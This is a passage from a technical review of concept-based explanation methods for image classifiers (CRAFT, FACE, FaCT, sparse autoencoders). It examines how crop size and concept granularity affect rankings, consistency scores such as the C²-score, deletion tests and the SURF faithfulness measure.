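The function $h$ stands for the rest of the network, which turns activations into class probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far these probabilities shift when activations rebuilt from the concepts replace the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Without the term, a small error in the activations can become a large error in the prediction. When Bhusal and colleagues rebuilt a ResNet-34's activations from CRAFT's concepts, the network recognised only 40% of the train pictures it had classified correctly before, compared with all of them when they used FACE's concepts.

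An explanation has a high deletion score if removing only a few concepts makes accuracy fall, and a high insertion score if adding back only a few makes it recover. Its Gini index is high if a few concepts account for most of the importance.

Bhusal and colleagues then varied the crop size for ResNet-34 on ImageNet and COCO. Crops larger than 60 pixels did better on all three scores but gave coarser pictures of the concepts, which can hide details that users need. The researchers chose 64 pixels as a compromise.

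This is evidence that small crops make the explanation less faithful, but it doesn't show that the network's concepts are larger than 60 pixels. The network may handle larger crops better because they look more like the images it saw in training. The threshold is consistent with this if FACE enlarges its crops to the input size, as CRAFT does, because a 60-pixel crop covers 7.2% of a 224 by 224 image and random crops in training usually cover at least 8%.

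The scores also depend on details unrelated to size. For the class "golf", changing only the starting values of the factorization raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. No people took part in the evaluation, so nobody knows how much the loss of detail matters to users.

Patch size can affect an explanation even when it hardly affects accuracy. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses CLIP to match named concepts to each patch of a bird photograph. Accuracy stayed about the same for all the patch sizes tested, but the model located concepts less well with 32-pixel patches than with 56-pixel ones. According to the paper, this is because CLIP can't reliably identify which part of the bird such a small patch shows. In the experiment by Panousis and colleagues, accuracy also stayed nearly constant, but the concept lists differed.

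*Aperture* (2026) comes closest to testing whether each concept needs a size of its own. It is a concept bottleneck for remote sensing, in which a vision-language model answers questions about named concepts in large images taken from above. The paper compared several ways of cropping on 800 sites, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight:

| What the model sees | Macro-F1 |
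|---|---|
| Best fixed crop (2,048 pixels) | 54.9% |
| A crop at each concept's own scale | 55.1% |
| Another way of matching concepts to crops | 51.3% |
| The whole 4,096-pixel image, shrunk to 224 pixels | 78.6% |

Smaller fixed crops did worse than the 2,048-pixel ones. Matching the crop to the concept made almost no difference to the predictions, whereas using the whole image made a large difference. The comparison between fixed and matched crops doesn't isolate the effect of size, because each fixed crop received all 113 questions, while the matched crops received only the questions suited to their scale. The test also measured only predictions, so the matched crops could still have located the concepts better.

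None of these experiments compared the concepts found in a network at different crop sizes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) has a design suited to that comparison. It applies CRAFT's procedure to images of 32 by 32 pixels at four scales: the whole image and crops of 18, 12 and 9 pixels, which cover 32%, 14% and 8% of the area. It then describes the same whole images with each of the four dictionaries. Because the network and the images stay the same, differences between the four descriptions can come only from the crops and from chance in the factorization.

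### How dividing a concept changes the ranking

Users rarely read a full list of concepts, so the order matters. Suppose a network gives "bus" a logit of 6 for a photograph, with "bus side" contributing 4 and "road" contributing 2. "Bus side" comes first. A method with smaller pieces might divide the side into "window" (1.5), "panel" (1.5) and "wheel" (1), which would put "road" first. A user who sees only the top concept would then conclude that the network recognises buses mainly by the road, although the network hasn't changed and the whole side still contributes twice as much as the road.

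In this example, adding up the parts recovers the original 4. That works for contributions that are exact sums, as in FaCT, but not for the importance scores of CRAFT and FACE. Both methods rank concepts by total Sobol indices. They multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the variation in the output depends on that concept. If the contributions simply add up, the index is proportional to the square of the contribution:

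| Concept | Contribution | Sobol index, side undivided | Sobol index, side divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus side | 4 | 80% | |
| Window | 1.5 | | 24% |
| Panel | 1.5 | | 24% |
| Wheel | 1 | | 11% |
| Road | 2 | 20% | 42% |

Squaring reduces the total importance of a concept that a method has divided. The three parts of the side together hold 58% of the importance, compared with 80% for the undivided side, and the share of "road" has doubled.

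The scores that Bhusal and colleagues used also depend on how finely a method divides the image. In the next table, a method with very large crops has merged the bus and the road into one concept. The Gini index assumes 25 concepts, the number FACE uses, with an importance of zero for all those not listed. For simplicity, the contributions serve as importance scores:

| Concepts | Logit lost when the top concept is removed | Gini index |
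|---|---|---|
| "Bus on road" (6) | 100% | 0.96 |
| "Bus side" (4), "road" (2) | 67% | 0.93 |
| "Road" (2), "window" (1.5), "panel" (1.5), "wheel" (1) | 33% | 0.86 |

The merged concept scores best on both measures, even though it is the least informative. Larger crops are more likely to contain several things, so merging could explain part of FACE's better scores above 60 pixels. With 64-pixel crops, FACE had a Gini index of 0.947 for ResNet-34 on COCO, close to the maximum of 0.96. An explanation would score 0.947 if one concept held about 84% of the importance and a second held the rest. The top concepts would have to be inspected to find out whether they are single patterns or mixtures.

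Other parts of the method also affect how concepts are ranked. CRAFT and FACE both learn from square crops, but for pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the body fur first. For the class "gray hair" in a hair-colour classifier, CRAFT pointed to the hair, ICE to the forehead and FACE to facial features. A change in ranking is therefore evidence about the effect of size only if the rest of the method stays the same.

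### Smaller parts and narrower meanings

Dividing "bus side" into windows, panels and wheels makes an explanation finer in space. Dividing "bus" into "school bus" and "city bus" makes it finer in meaning, but each of the new concepts can fill as much of the image as the old one. The two kinds of granularity can vary independently:

| | Broad meaning | Narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large region | Vehicle | School bus |
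| Small region | Wheel | Wheel of a school bus |

Crop size mainly affects how finely an explanation divides the image, while the number of concepts mainly affects how finely it divides meaning, since a method with few directions has to use each of them for many things. When Bhusal and colleagues raised the number of FACE's concepts from 5 to 50, the deletion and insertion scores improved sharply up to 25 and then levelled off. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) found a similar pattern with named concepts. The top class matched CLIP's for 69% of images with 250 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 93% with 4,751. A shorter vocabulary is easier to read, but the explanation then describes a classifier that disagrees with CLIP more often.

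Larger dictionaries also have drawbacks. *CFM* (2026) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 concepts. Classification accuracy increased with dictionary size, but the concepts scored lower on consistency. The concepts matched locations in the image about equally well at all three sizes, which suggests that a designer can refine the meaning of concepts without changing where they appear.

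The choice of layer, by contrast, affects both kinds of granularity. The patterns change with depth, as the concepts from FaCT and VCC showed, and so does the size of the area that neurons respond to most. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method that explains networks through groups of neurons, tests each neuron on crops whose sides are 100%, 50% and 25% as long as the image's. Neurons in early layers often responded most to small crops, and those in later layers to large ones.

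Part of this result may reflect how many crops of each size were available. Neighbouring crops overlap by half, so if they cover the image evenly, each image yields 49 small crops, 9 medium ones and 1 full view. Small crops would then make up 83% of the examples even if neurons responded equally to all sizes. This could explain the result in the lower layers but not in the later ones, where large crops were common even though few were available. Moving to an earlier layer to get narrower concepts may therefore also change their size.

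### CRAFT's sub-concepts

Fel and colleagues look for sub-concepts in earlier layers because patterns that are distinct there can merge in later layers. A classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so it makes the activations for images of one class more and more alike.

To divide concept $j$, CRAFT takes the crops in which it is strongest:

$$\mathcal{C}_j=\{\mathbf{X}_i:\ U_{ij}>\lambda_j\},$$

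where $\mathbf{X}_i$ is a crop, $U_{ij}$ is the amount of the concept in it, and $\lambda_j$ is the 90th percentile of these amounts. Out of 1,000 crops, 100 remain. CRAFT passes them through the network again, but only as far as an earlier layer, and factorizes the activations there. The resulting directions are the sub-concepts. Users can repeat the procedure on any sub-concept that is still unclear.

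The crops keep their size, so this procedure doesn't adapt the learning piece to the concept. It can separate two kinds of wheel, or a wheel from the panel above it, but it can't combine parts into a whole bus. It also ignores the 90% of crops in which the concept is weaker. Because CRAFT averages activations over the crop, the strongest crops will often be those that the concept fills. Sub-concepts of "fur" might then cover different close-ups of fur and leave out distant fur.

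In experiments published in 2023, Fel and colleagues tested whether people find sub-concepts more coherent than the concepts they come from. Of the 73 unpaid volunteers, 36 worked in machine learning and were recruited through the researchers' laboratory and company, and 37 had no such expertise.

In the first experiment, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. Random guessing would find the right crop 20% of the time. In the second experiment, each person saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better. Each person did this 15 times, and random guessing would pick each group 50% of the time.

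| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop among sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% | 75.0% |

People found the odd crop far more often than they would have by guessing, so both kinds of group were fairly coherent. Sub-concepts improved scores by less than one correct answer out of 15, and the improvement was not statistically significant for experts.

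The preference for sub-concepts in the second experiment was much clearer (p < 0.001 in both groups), but the task favoured them. A narrower set of images looks more like the crop in question, so it will usually seem a better fit. A set of near-identical photographs would do better still, without explaining any more about the network. The experiment shows that the sub-concepts are more uniform, but not that they have the right granularity for explaining a decision. It also doesn't test spatial size, because all the crops came from the same cropping procedure.

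### Dictionaries with several levels

CRAFT refines a concept only when a user asks for it. A hierarchical sparse autoencoder instead learns broad and narrow descriptions in one training run. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, built one for CLIP. Instead of keeping one fixed number $k$ of active entries, as FaCT's SAE does, theirs rebuilds the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ for several values of $k$ at once, usually powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and adds up the errors:

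$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the vector rebuilt from the $k_i$ strongest entries, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of level $i$. Suppose an image activates "dog" at 5, "terrier" at 3, "collar" at 2 and "grass" at 1. The first level describes the image with "dog" alone, the second with "dog" and "terrier", and the third with all four. Since the error at the first level counts, training favours entries that describe much of an image on their own. The researchers tried equal weights and larger weights for levels with few entries.

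They then rebuilt CLIP's vectors from a growing number of entries, starting with the strongest. Ordinary SAEs trained with 32 or 64 active entries stopped improving soon after that number, while the hierarchical one kept improving. With very few entries, the hierarchical SAE did slightly worse than the ordinary one trained for 32. A single dictionary can therefore supply both short and long explanations, but users have to choose the length, because even the version that emphasises short descriptions has roughly 1,050 of its 6,144 entries (about 17%) active for an average image.

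These results don't establish that the SAE has learned a hierarchy from coarse concepts to fine ones, although Zaigrajew and colleagues take them as evidence that it has. In any SAE, the strongest entry is also among the two strongest, so the levels are always nested, and a better reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE represents "terrier" as a kind of "dog". It would be more direct to test whether narrow entries are active only when a matching broad entry is active too. Naming the entries would also help, but the researchers could confidently match only 140 of the 6,144 to words.

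The hierarchy also has no spatial dimension. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the SAE on pooled features, with one vector per image. "Beach" and "sunglasses" would both apply to the whole image, and their activations would not show that one covers a larger area.

Broad and narrow concepts can also interfere with each other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrated this with artificial data in which the correct hierarchy was known. In an ordinary SAE with 20 entries, a broad "parent" entry stayed inactive whenever one of its narrower "children" was active. Including the parent's direction in the child's lets an SAE use one fewer active entry. The paper proposes a dictionary whose first entries must be able to rebuild the input without the later ones, which encourages the SAE to store broad concepts in those first entries.

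If the same thing happened in an SAE that processes grid positions, changing the granularity in meaning would change the measured spatial size. Suppose "fur" becomes inactive wherever "curly fur" is active. The concept region for "fur" would then exclude the curly part of the dog and shrink, even though the network still represents the whole coat as fur.

### Crops that are too small or too large

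A crop can be too small for anyone to name what it shows. A 16-pixel square from the side of a school bus is plain yellow and could also come from a taxi or a banana. "Yellow" is the correct name if the network responds only to the colour, but if it responds to a row of windows in a yellow panel, the crop leaves out the windows. CLIP's difficulty with 32-pixel patches of birds shows that models have this problem too.

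A crop that is too large can hide a network's reliance on the background. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT found two separate concepts that influenced the prediction, "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when they clear snow. The network had apparently learned to recognise the setting in which people use shovels. If every crop had been large enough to show a person, a shovel and the ground together, CRAFT might have found a single concept, "person with a shovel", which would have seemed a sensible reason for the prediction.

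The right crop size depends on the concept. A 64-pixel crop is too small for a whole bus but too large for a dog's eye, and shrinking it to fit the eye would cut the bus into even smaller pieces.

If NMF merges an object with its background, as it might with the button and the cotton, the user can't predict how the network will respond to the object on a different background. In the invented bus example, the side of the bus contributes 4 to the logit and the road contributes 2, so a user who sees both numbers can estimate that the logit would fall to about 4 if the bus stood on grass. If the explanation shows only that "bus on road" contributes 6, the user can't tell whether the logit would fall to 5 or to 1.

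## How can concepts of different sizes be compared fairly?

Researchers need to score concepts to decide whether "bus on road" describes a network better than "bus" and "road" do separately. Most scores measure either faithfulness or consistency, which is whether a concept picks out the same kind of thing in every image. Both kinds of score can favour concepts of a certain size.

### Overlap with annotated parts

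One way to measure consistency is to compare concept regions with object parts that people have outlined. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the area that at least one of them covers. With made-up sizes, four concepts that each mark their pattern perfectly would get very different scores:

| Concept region | Best-matching annotation | IoU |
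|---|---|---|
| A dog's head | Head | 1 |
| A blaze (a stripe on the face) of 600 pixels | Head, 6,000 pixels | 0.1 |
| A whole dog, annotated as four parts of equal area | Any one part | 0.25 |
| A ship's mast | None | 0 |

The concept that best matches the annotators' idea of a part gets the best score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found mismatches when they compared FaCT's concepts with PartImageNet, a dataset of annotated object parts. The annotations left out ship masts, grass, helmets and minivan windows, and they divided dogs at a different granularity from FaCT's "dog blaze" concept.

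The choice of dataset can change a neuron's label even when the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two annotated datasets. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

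Huang, Xue and colleagues introduced a consistency score for prototypes in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). They enlarge a prototype's similarity map to the size of the image, draw a box of fixed size around its highest point, and record which annotated part points lie inside. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part falls inside the box in a large enough share of the test images of its class, and the score is the percentage of consistent prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) later used the score to compare methods on photographs of birds. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe it as an IoU with part annotations, which is a different procedure from the one in the 2022 paper.

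This score therefore has a fixed size built into it. A prototype for a beak scores well if its peak stays near the beak. A prototype for plumage may peak on the breast in half the images and on the wing in the other half. If the box is too small to contain both points, neither part reaches a threshold such as 80%, and the prototype counts as inconsistent even though it always marks plumage. A larger box would help the plumage prototype, but would also let an imprecise beak prototype pass more easily.

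### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues proposed the C²-score, which replaces annotations with the features of DINOv2. These features tend to be similar for corresponding parts of different objects, even if nobody has named the part. The calculation has four steps:

1. DINOv2 turns each image into a grid of vectors, and a second network, LoftUp, enlarges the grid until every pixel has a vector. The researchers subtract the dataset's average vector because LoftUp otherwise makes even unrelated pixels look similar.
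2. They rescale the concept's attribution map so that it adds up to 1, and use it to compute a weighted average of the pixel vectors. If $A_I(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ in image $I$ and $\mathbf{d}_I(p)$ is its vector, the average is $\mathbf{e}_I=\sum_p A_I(p)\,\mathbf{d}_I(p)$.
3. They compare the averages from every pair of images by their cosine, giving more weight to images in which the concept is more active. With activations $S_I$ that add up to 1 over all images, the consistency of the concept is

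$$\sum_{I\ne J} S_I\,S_J\,\cos(\mathbf{e}_I,\mathbf{e}_J).$$

4. They average the consistency over all concepts and subtract the consistency of random attribution maps.

For example, suppose that the maps for a "helmet" concept lie entirely on the helmet in two images, and that all helmet pixels have the same vector $\mathbf{h}$. The cosine between the two average vectors is then 1. Now suppose that half of each map falls on the background, with vectors $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the averages are $\tfrac12\mathbf{h}+\tfrac12\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\tfrac12\mathbf{h}+\tfrac12\mathbf{b}_2$. Their dot product is 1/4 and each has a squared length of 1/2, so the cosine is 0.5.

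Small errors cost much less. With 80% of each map on the helmet, the cosine is 0.94, and with only 20% it is 0.06.

The random baseline matters because images of the same class resemble each other. Random maps had a consistency of 0.0005 over all images but 0.4008 within one class. Without a correction, CRAFT would benefit from learning separate concepts for each class, because its concepts would be tested only on similar images.

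In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had an average C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the same B-cos network. A channel is one entry of the activation vector, used as a concept without any dictionary. FaCT's concepts also scored higher than the channels in the third block of DenseNet-121 (0.39 compared with 0.11) and, on the bird dataset, in the last block of a ResNet-34 (0.58 compared with 0.32).

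These comparisons use the same network and attribution method, so they are good evidence that the sparse autoencoder finds more consistent directions than the channels do. But they aren't evidence about size, because both kinds of concept come from single grid positions and neither has a limit on the area of its map.

### Whether the score depends on area

The C²-score has no term for area, but averaging over a larger area can raise it. Suppose that each fur patch's vector is the sum of two equally long parts, one shared by all fur and one unique to that patch and orthogonal to all the other parts. If a map covers one patch in each of two images, the cosine between the images' average vectors is 0.5. If it covers nine patches in each image, the unique parts mostly average out and the cosine rises to 0.9. A small concept such as "eye" could therefore score lower than "fur" even if its individual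 patches are just as consistent.

Averaging can also hide misplaced attribution. In the helmet example, half of each map fell on a uniform background, which lowered the cosine to 0.5. If that half were spread evenly over ten unrelated kinds of background, the maps would be just as wrong, but the cosine would be 0.91, almost as high as for a perfect map.

A large area can also lower a concept's score, for example if a "shoreline" concept includes different proportions of sand, water and people in each image. These examples show only that area can affect the score. A plot of C²-score against spatial size would show which effect is stronger, but the *FaCT* paper reports both quantities without reporting how they are related.

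The random baseline doesn't correct for area, because its maps are drawn without regard to the size of any concept. A fairer baseline would move each concept's own map to random places in the same images. The moved maps would have the same area and unevenness as the original, so the original could score higher only because of its position.

This baseline would also solve a problem with the choice of images. The score subtracts only 0.0005 from every concept in a shared dictionary, even one that is active in just one class. Such a concept could reach about 0.40 with random maps, which is more than FaCT's average of 0.37. Part of FaCT's advantage over the channels may come from selecting more similar images. This does improve consistency, but it doesn't show that the concept regions are better.

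How much to trust the score also depends on which map is used. Fel and colleagues found an "elsewhere" concept for rabbits that is active in the background, although the evidence for it is the rabbit itself. This concept would probably score low with a map of where it is active, since backgrounds vary, and high with a map of the evidence.

### The comparison with CRAFT

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report that FaCT's concepts are more consistent than CRAFT's, in a plot that shows the percentage of concepts in each range of scores. They trained CRAFT with 16 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 16,000 in total, which is close to FaCT's 16,384. But several other things differed:

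| | FaCT | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Network | B-cos ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
| Decomposition | Sparse autoencoder | NMF |
| Concepts | Shared by all classes | Separate for each class |
| Attribution map | Exact pixel contributions | Concept amounts enlarged from the grid |
| Random baseline | 0.0005 | 0.4008 |

Any of these could cause the difference in score, so the difference can't show how fixed-size crops affect consistency. The blur of the enlarged maps alone puts CRAFT at a disadvantage for small concepts.

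The last row may also be unfair to CRAFT. Both methods could find the same "ping-pong ball" concept, active in the same images of one class and with identical maps. If its consistency before the correction were 0.70, it would score 0.70 in FaCT but 0.30 in CRAFT, where even a perfectly consistent concept can't score above 0.60. Comparing each concept with random maps on its own images would treat both methods alike.

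Researchers could isolate the effect of size by training the same kind of dictionary on crops of several sizes from one B-cos network, sharing the concepts across classes, and computing every map the same way. The comparison would still need a baseline that accounts for area.

Later work has also used the C²-score. *CFM* scored about as well as the hierarchical SAE by Zaigrajew and colleagues, but did better on separate measures of locality, consistency and impurity. Two methods with similar C²-scores can evidently differ in how well their concepts match regions of an image.

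### What people made of the maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked people to judge the concepts. They drew 200 FaCT concepts at random from DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one, along with 60 channels of the same B-cos network. For each, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. Each FaCT concept had two versions, one with attribution maps and one without, and no participant saw both.

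People rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels in both layers. Adding the maps raised ratings by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts and by less for late-layer ones. The simple patterns of early layers are hard to guess from whole photographs. In slides by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, the four concepts that gained most rose from 1.0 to 3.2, from 2.0 to 3.8, from 2.0 to 5.0 and from 1.8 to 4.3.

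The gain may be somewhat inflated because the plot of the maps' effect includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. The survey divided 38 people among ten groups, so each version of a concept received only about four ratings. Some of these concepts will have scored low by chance, and a second group would probably have rated them higher even without maps. Comparing the scores with and without maps for all 200 concepts would avoid this selection.

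As in the study of CRAFT's maps, the benefit could come from seeing a concept's location rather than its size. A third version, with a square of fixed size around the strongest point of each map, would distinguish the two explanations. If people rated "curve" as highly with the square as with the map, the benefit would come from location.

The ratings do offer some support for the C²-score. For each participant, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the ratings of late-layer concepts and their C²-scores, where 1 means the same order. All 38 correlations were positive, 33 were above 0.4 and 20 were above 0.7. But the ratings and scores could also agree because both are biased towards large, uniform textures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed to test the score could provide more insight.

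A high rating also doesn't mean that an explanation helps people understand the network. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants who saw explanations with eight named concepts predicted a model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw only example images.

### Removing a concept

Consistency does not measure whether the network uses a concept. To test this, researchers usually remove the concept and measure how the output changes. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) defines faithfulness as the change in output after either removing the concept completely or making a tiny change to the activations.

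*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) sorts such tests by what they remove. ACE, MCD and HU-MCD hide pixels, while CRAFT sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations without it. Size affects these two kinds of test differently.

When a test hides pixels, a large region can lower the output more simply because more of the image is missing. The invented numbers below compare fur with an eye. The control column gives the drop after hiding a region of the same size and shape in a random place:

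| Hidden region | Pixels | Drop in the class score | Drop per 1,000 pixels | Drop in the control | Drop beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 25,000 | 60 points | 2.4 points | 50 points | 10 points |
| Eye | 400 | 8 points | 20 points | 1 point | 7 points |

The fur is far more important by total drop, the eye is far more important per pixel, and the two are about equally important compared with the control. Dividing by area is also biased, because it favours concepts whose evidence is concentrated in a few pixels. The control is usually the better choice, but it becomes less reliable for very large regions. If the fur fills half the image, a random region of the same size will usually hide much of it too.

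When a test removes a concept from the activations, area matters for a better reason. The network can add up evidence from every position where the concept is active. Suppose that "fur" is active at 25 grid positions and adds 0.1 to the logit at each, while "eye" is active at one position and adds 1.5. "Fur" contributes 2.5 in total, so deleting it should lower the logit more than deleting "eye", and correcting for area would hide this difference.

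But removing a larger area can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests can't measure faithfulness properly because setting something to zero may not remove the concept completely and may affect other concepts. They also argue that it can produce images or activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the network's output for these may have little to do with how it normally works. Both problems are likely to grow with the area changed. For example, a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is much less natural than one with a small black spot.

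Deleting the always-active concepts in FaCT's early layers ruins accuracy but reveals little about any particular visual pattern. A useful control would remove an equal amount of activation in a random direction at the same positions.

Deletion tests are fairer when they compare two rankings of the same concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's contributions with other measures of importance this way, because different sets of concepts would also differ in number and in how importance is distributed among them. The problem remains when methods use different regions. *ConEx* (2026), for example, still reveals and hides concepts outlined by SAM, in 1,000 images from 100 classes.

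### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), removes nothing. If an explanation lists how strongly each concept is present and how important it is, a reader should be able to multiply these numbers and add up the results to get the network's output. SURF does this for every class $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_{k}\alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k},$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. This simple sum is the surrogate, a stand-in for the network's last layer. SURF compares it with the real output in two ways. One is the average error of the logits. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the surrogate gives 50%, 40% and 10%, the probability error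 is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked whether measures of this kind can recognise a bad explanation. They used the weights of a network's own last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. They compared SURF with the measures introduced alongside ICE and ConceptSHAP, a method that looks for concepts sufficient to preserve accuracy. The table shows the probability error, which should start at 0 and rise:

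| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's measure uses a small network trained to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and it gave the fully random explanation the best score of the three.

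*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes of objects. Each method found five concepts per class. According to the supplement, the SAE had 505 shared concepts, to match the others' total, with five active at a time.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
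| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, another matrix factorization. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CRAFT's surrogate usually picks the right class but gets the probabilities badly wrong.

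Crop size is unlikely to be the main reason for CRAFT's higher errors. SURF applies CRAFT's class-specific concepts to images of every class, where they may fit poorly. CRAFT's importances are also Sobol indices, which are not designed to be weights in a sum. The SAE learned from single grid positions, which all have the same size, and still had the lowest errors on this task. In a test on face attributes, however, MCD had a lower logit error than the SAE (2.83 compared with 3.16).

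SURF avoids the main problem of deletion tests because it gives large concepts no advantage. In the bus example, "bus on road" (with a contribution of 6) and the pair "bus side" (4) and "road" (2) both reproduce the logit exactly, so SURF would rate them equally, whereas deleting the top concept favours the merged one. But SURF therefore can't detect when a merged concept is uninformative. It also can't check whether a concept region has the right extent, because it works on the last layer, after the network has averaged over all positions.

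The comparison between MCD and HU-MCD comes closest to a test of region size. According to the supplement, the only material difference is that MCD discovers concepts from grid positions and HU-MCD from segments. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD was more faithful. Both improved as the number of concepts grew, but MCD overtook HU-MCD.

One possible explanation is that a few large segments cover more of what the network uses than a few small pieces do, and that this advantage disappears with enough small pieces. The experiment can't confirm this, because HU-MCD also changes the boundaries and masks the surroundings of each segment. But the experiment does show that which method performs better can depend on the number of concepts, so a fair comparison should report results for several numbers of concepts.

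Results for short lists may matter more to users. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, but 56.8% when it used 32.
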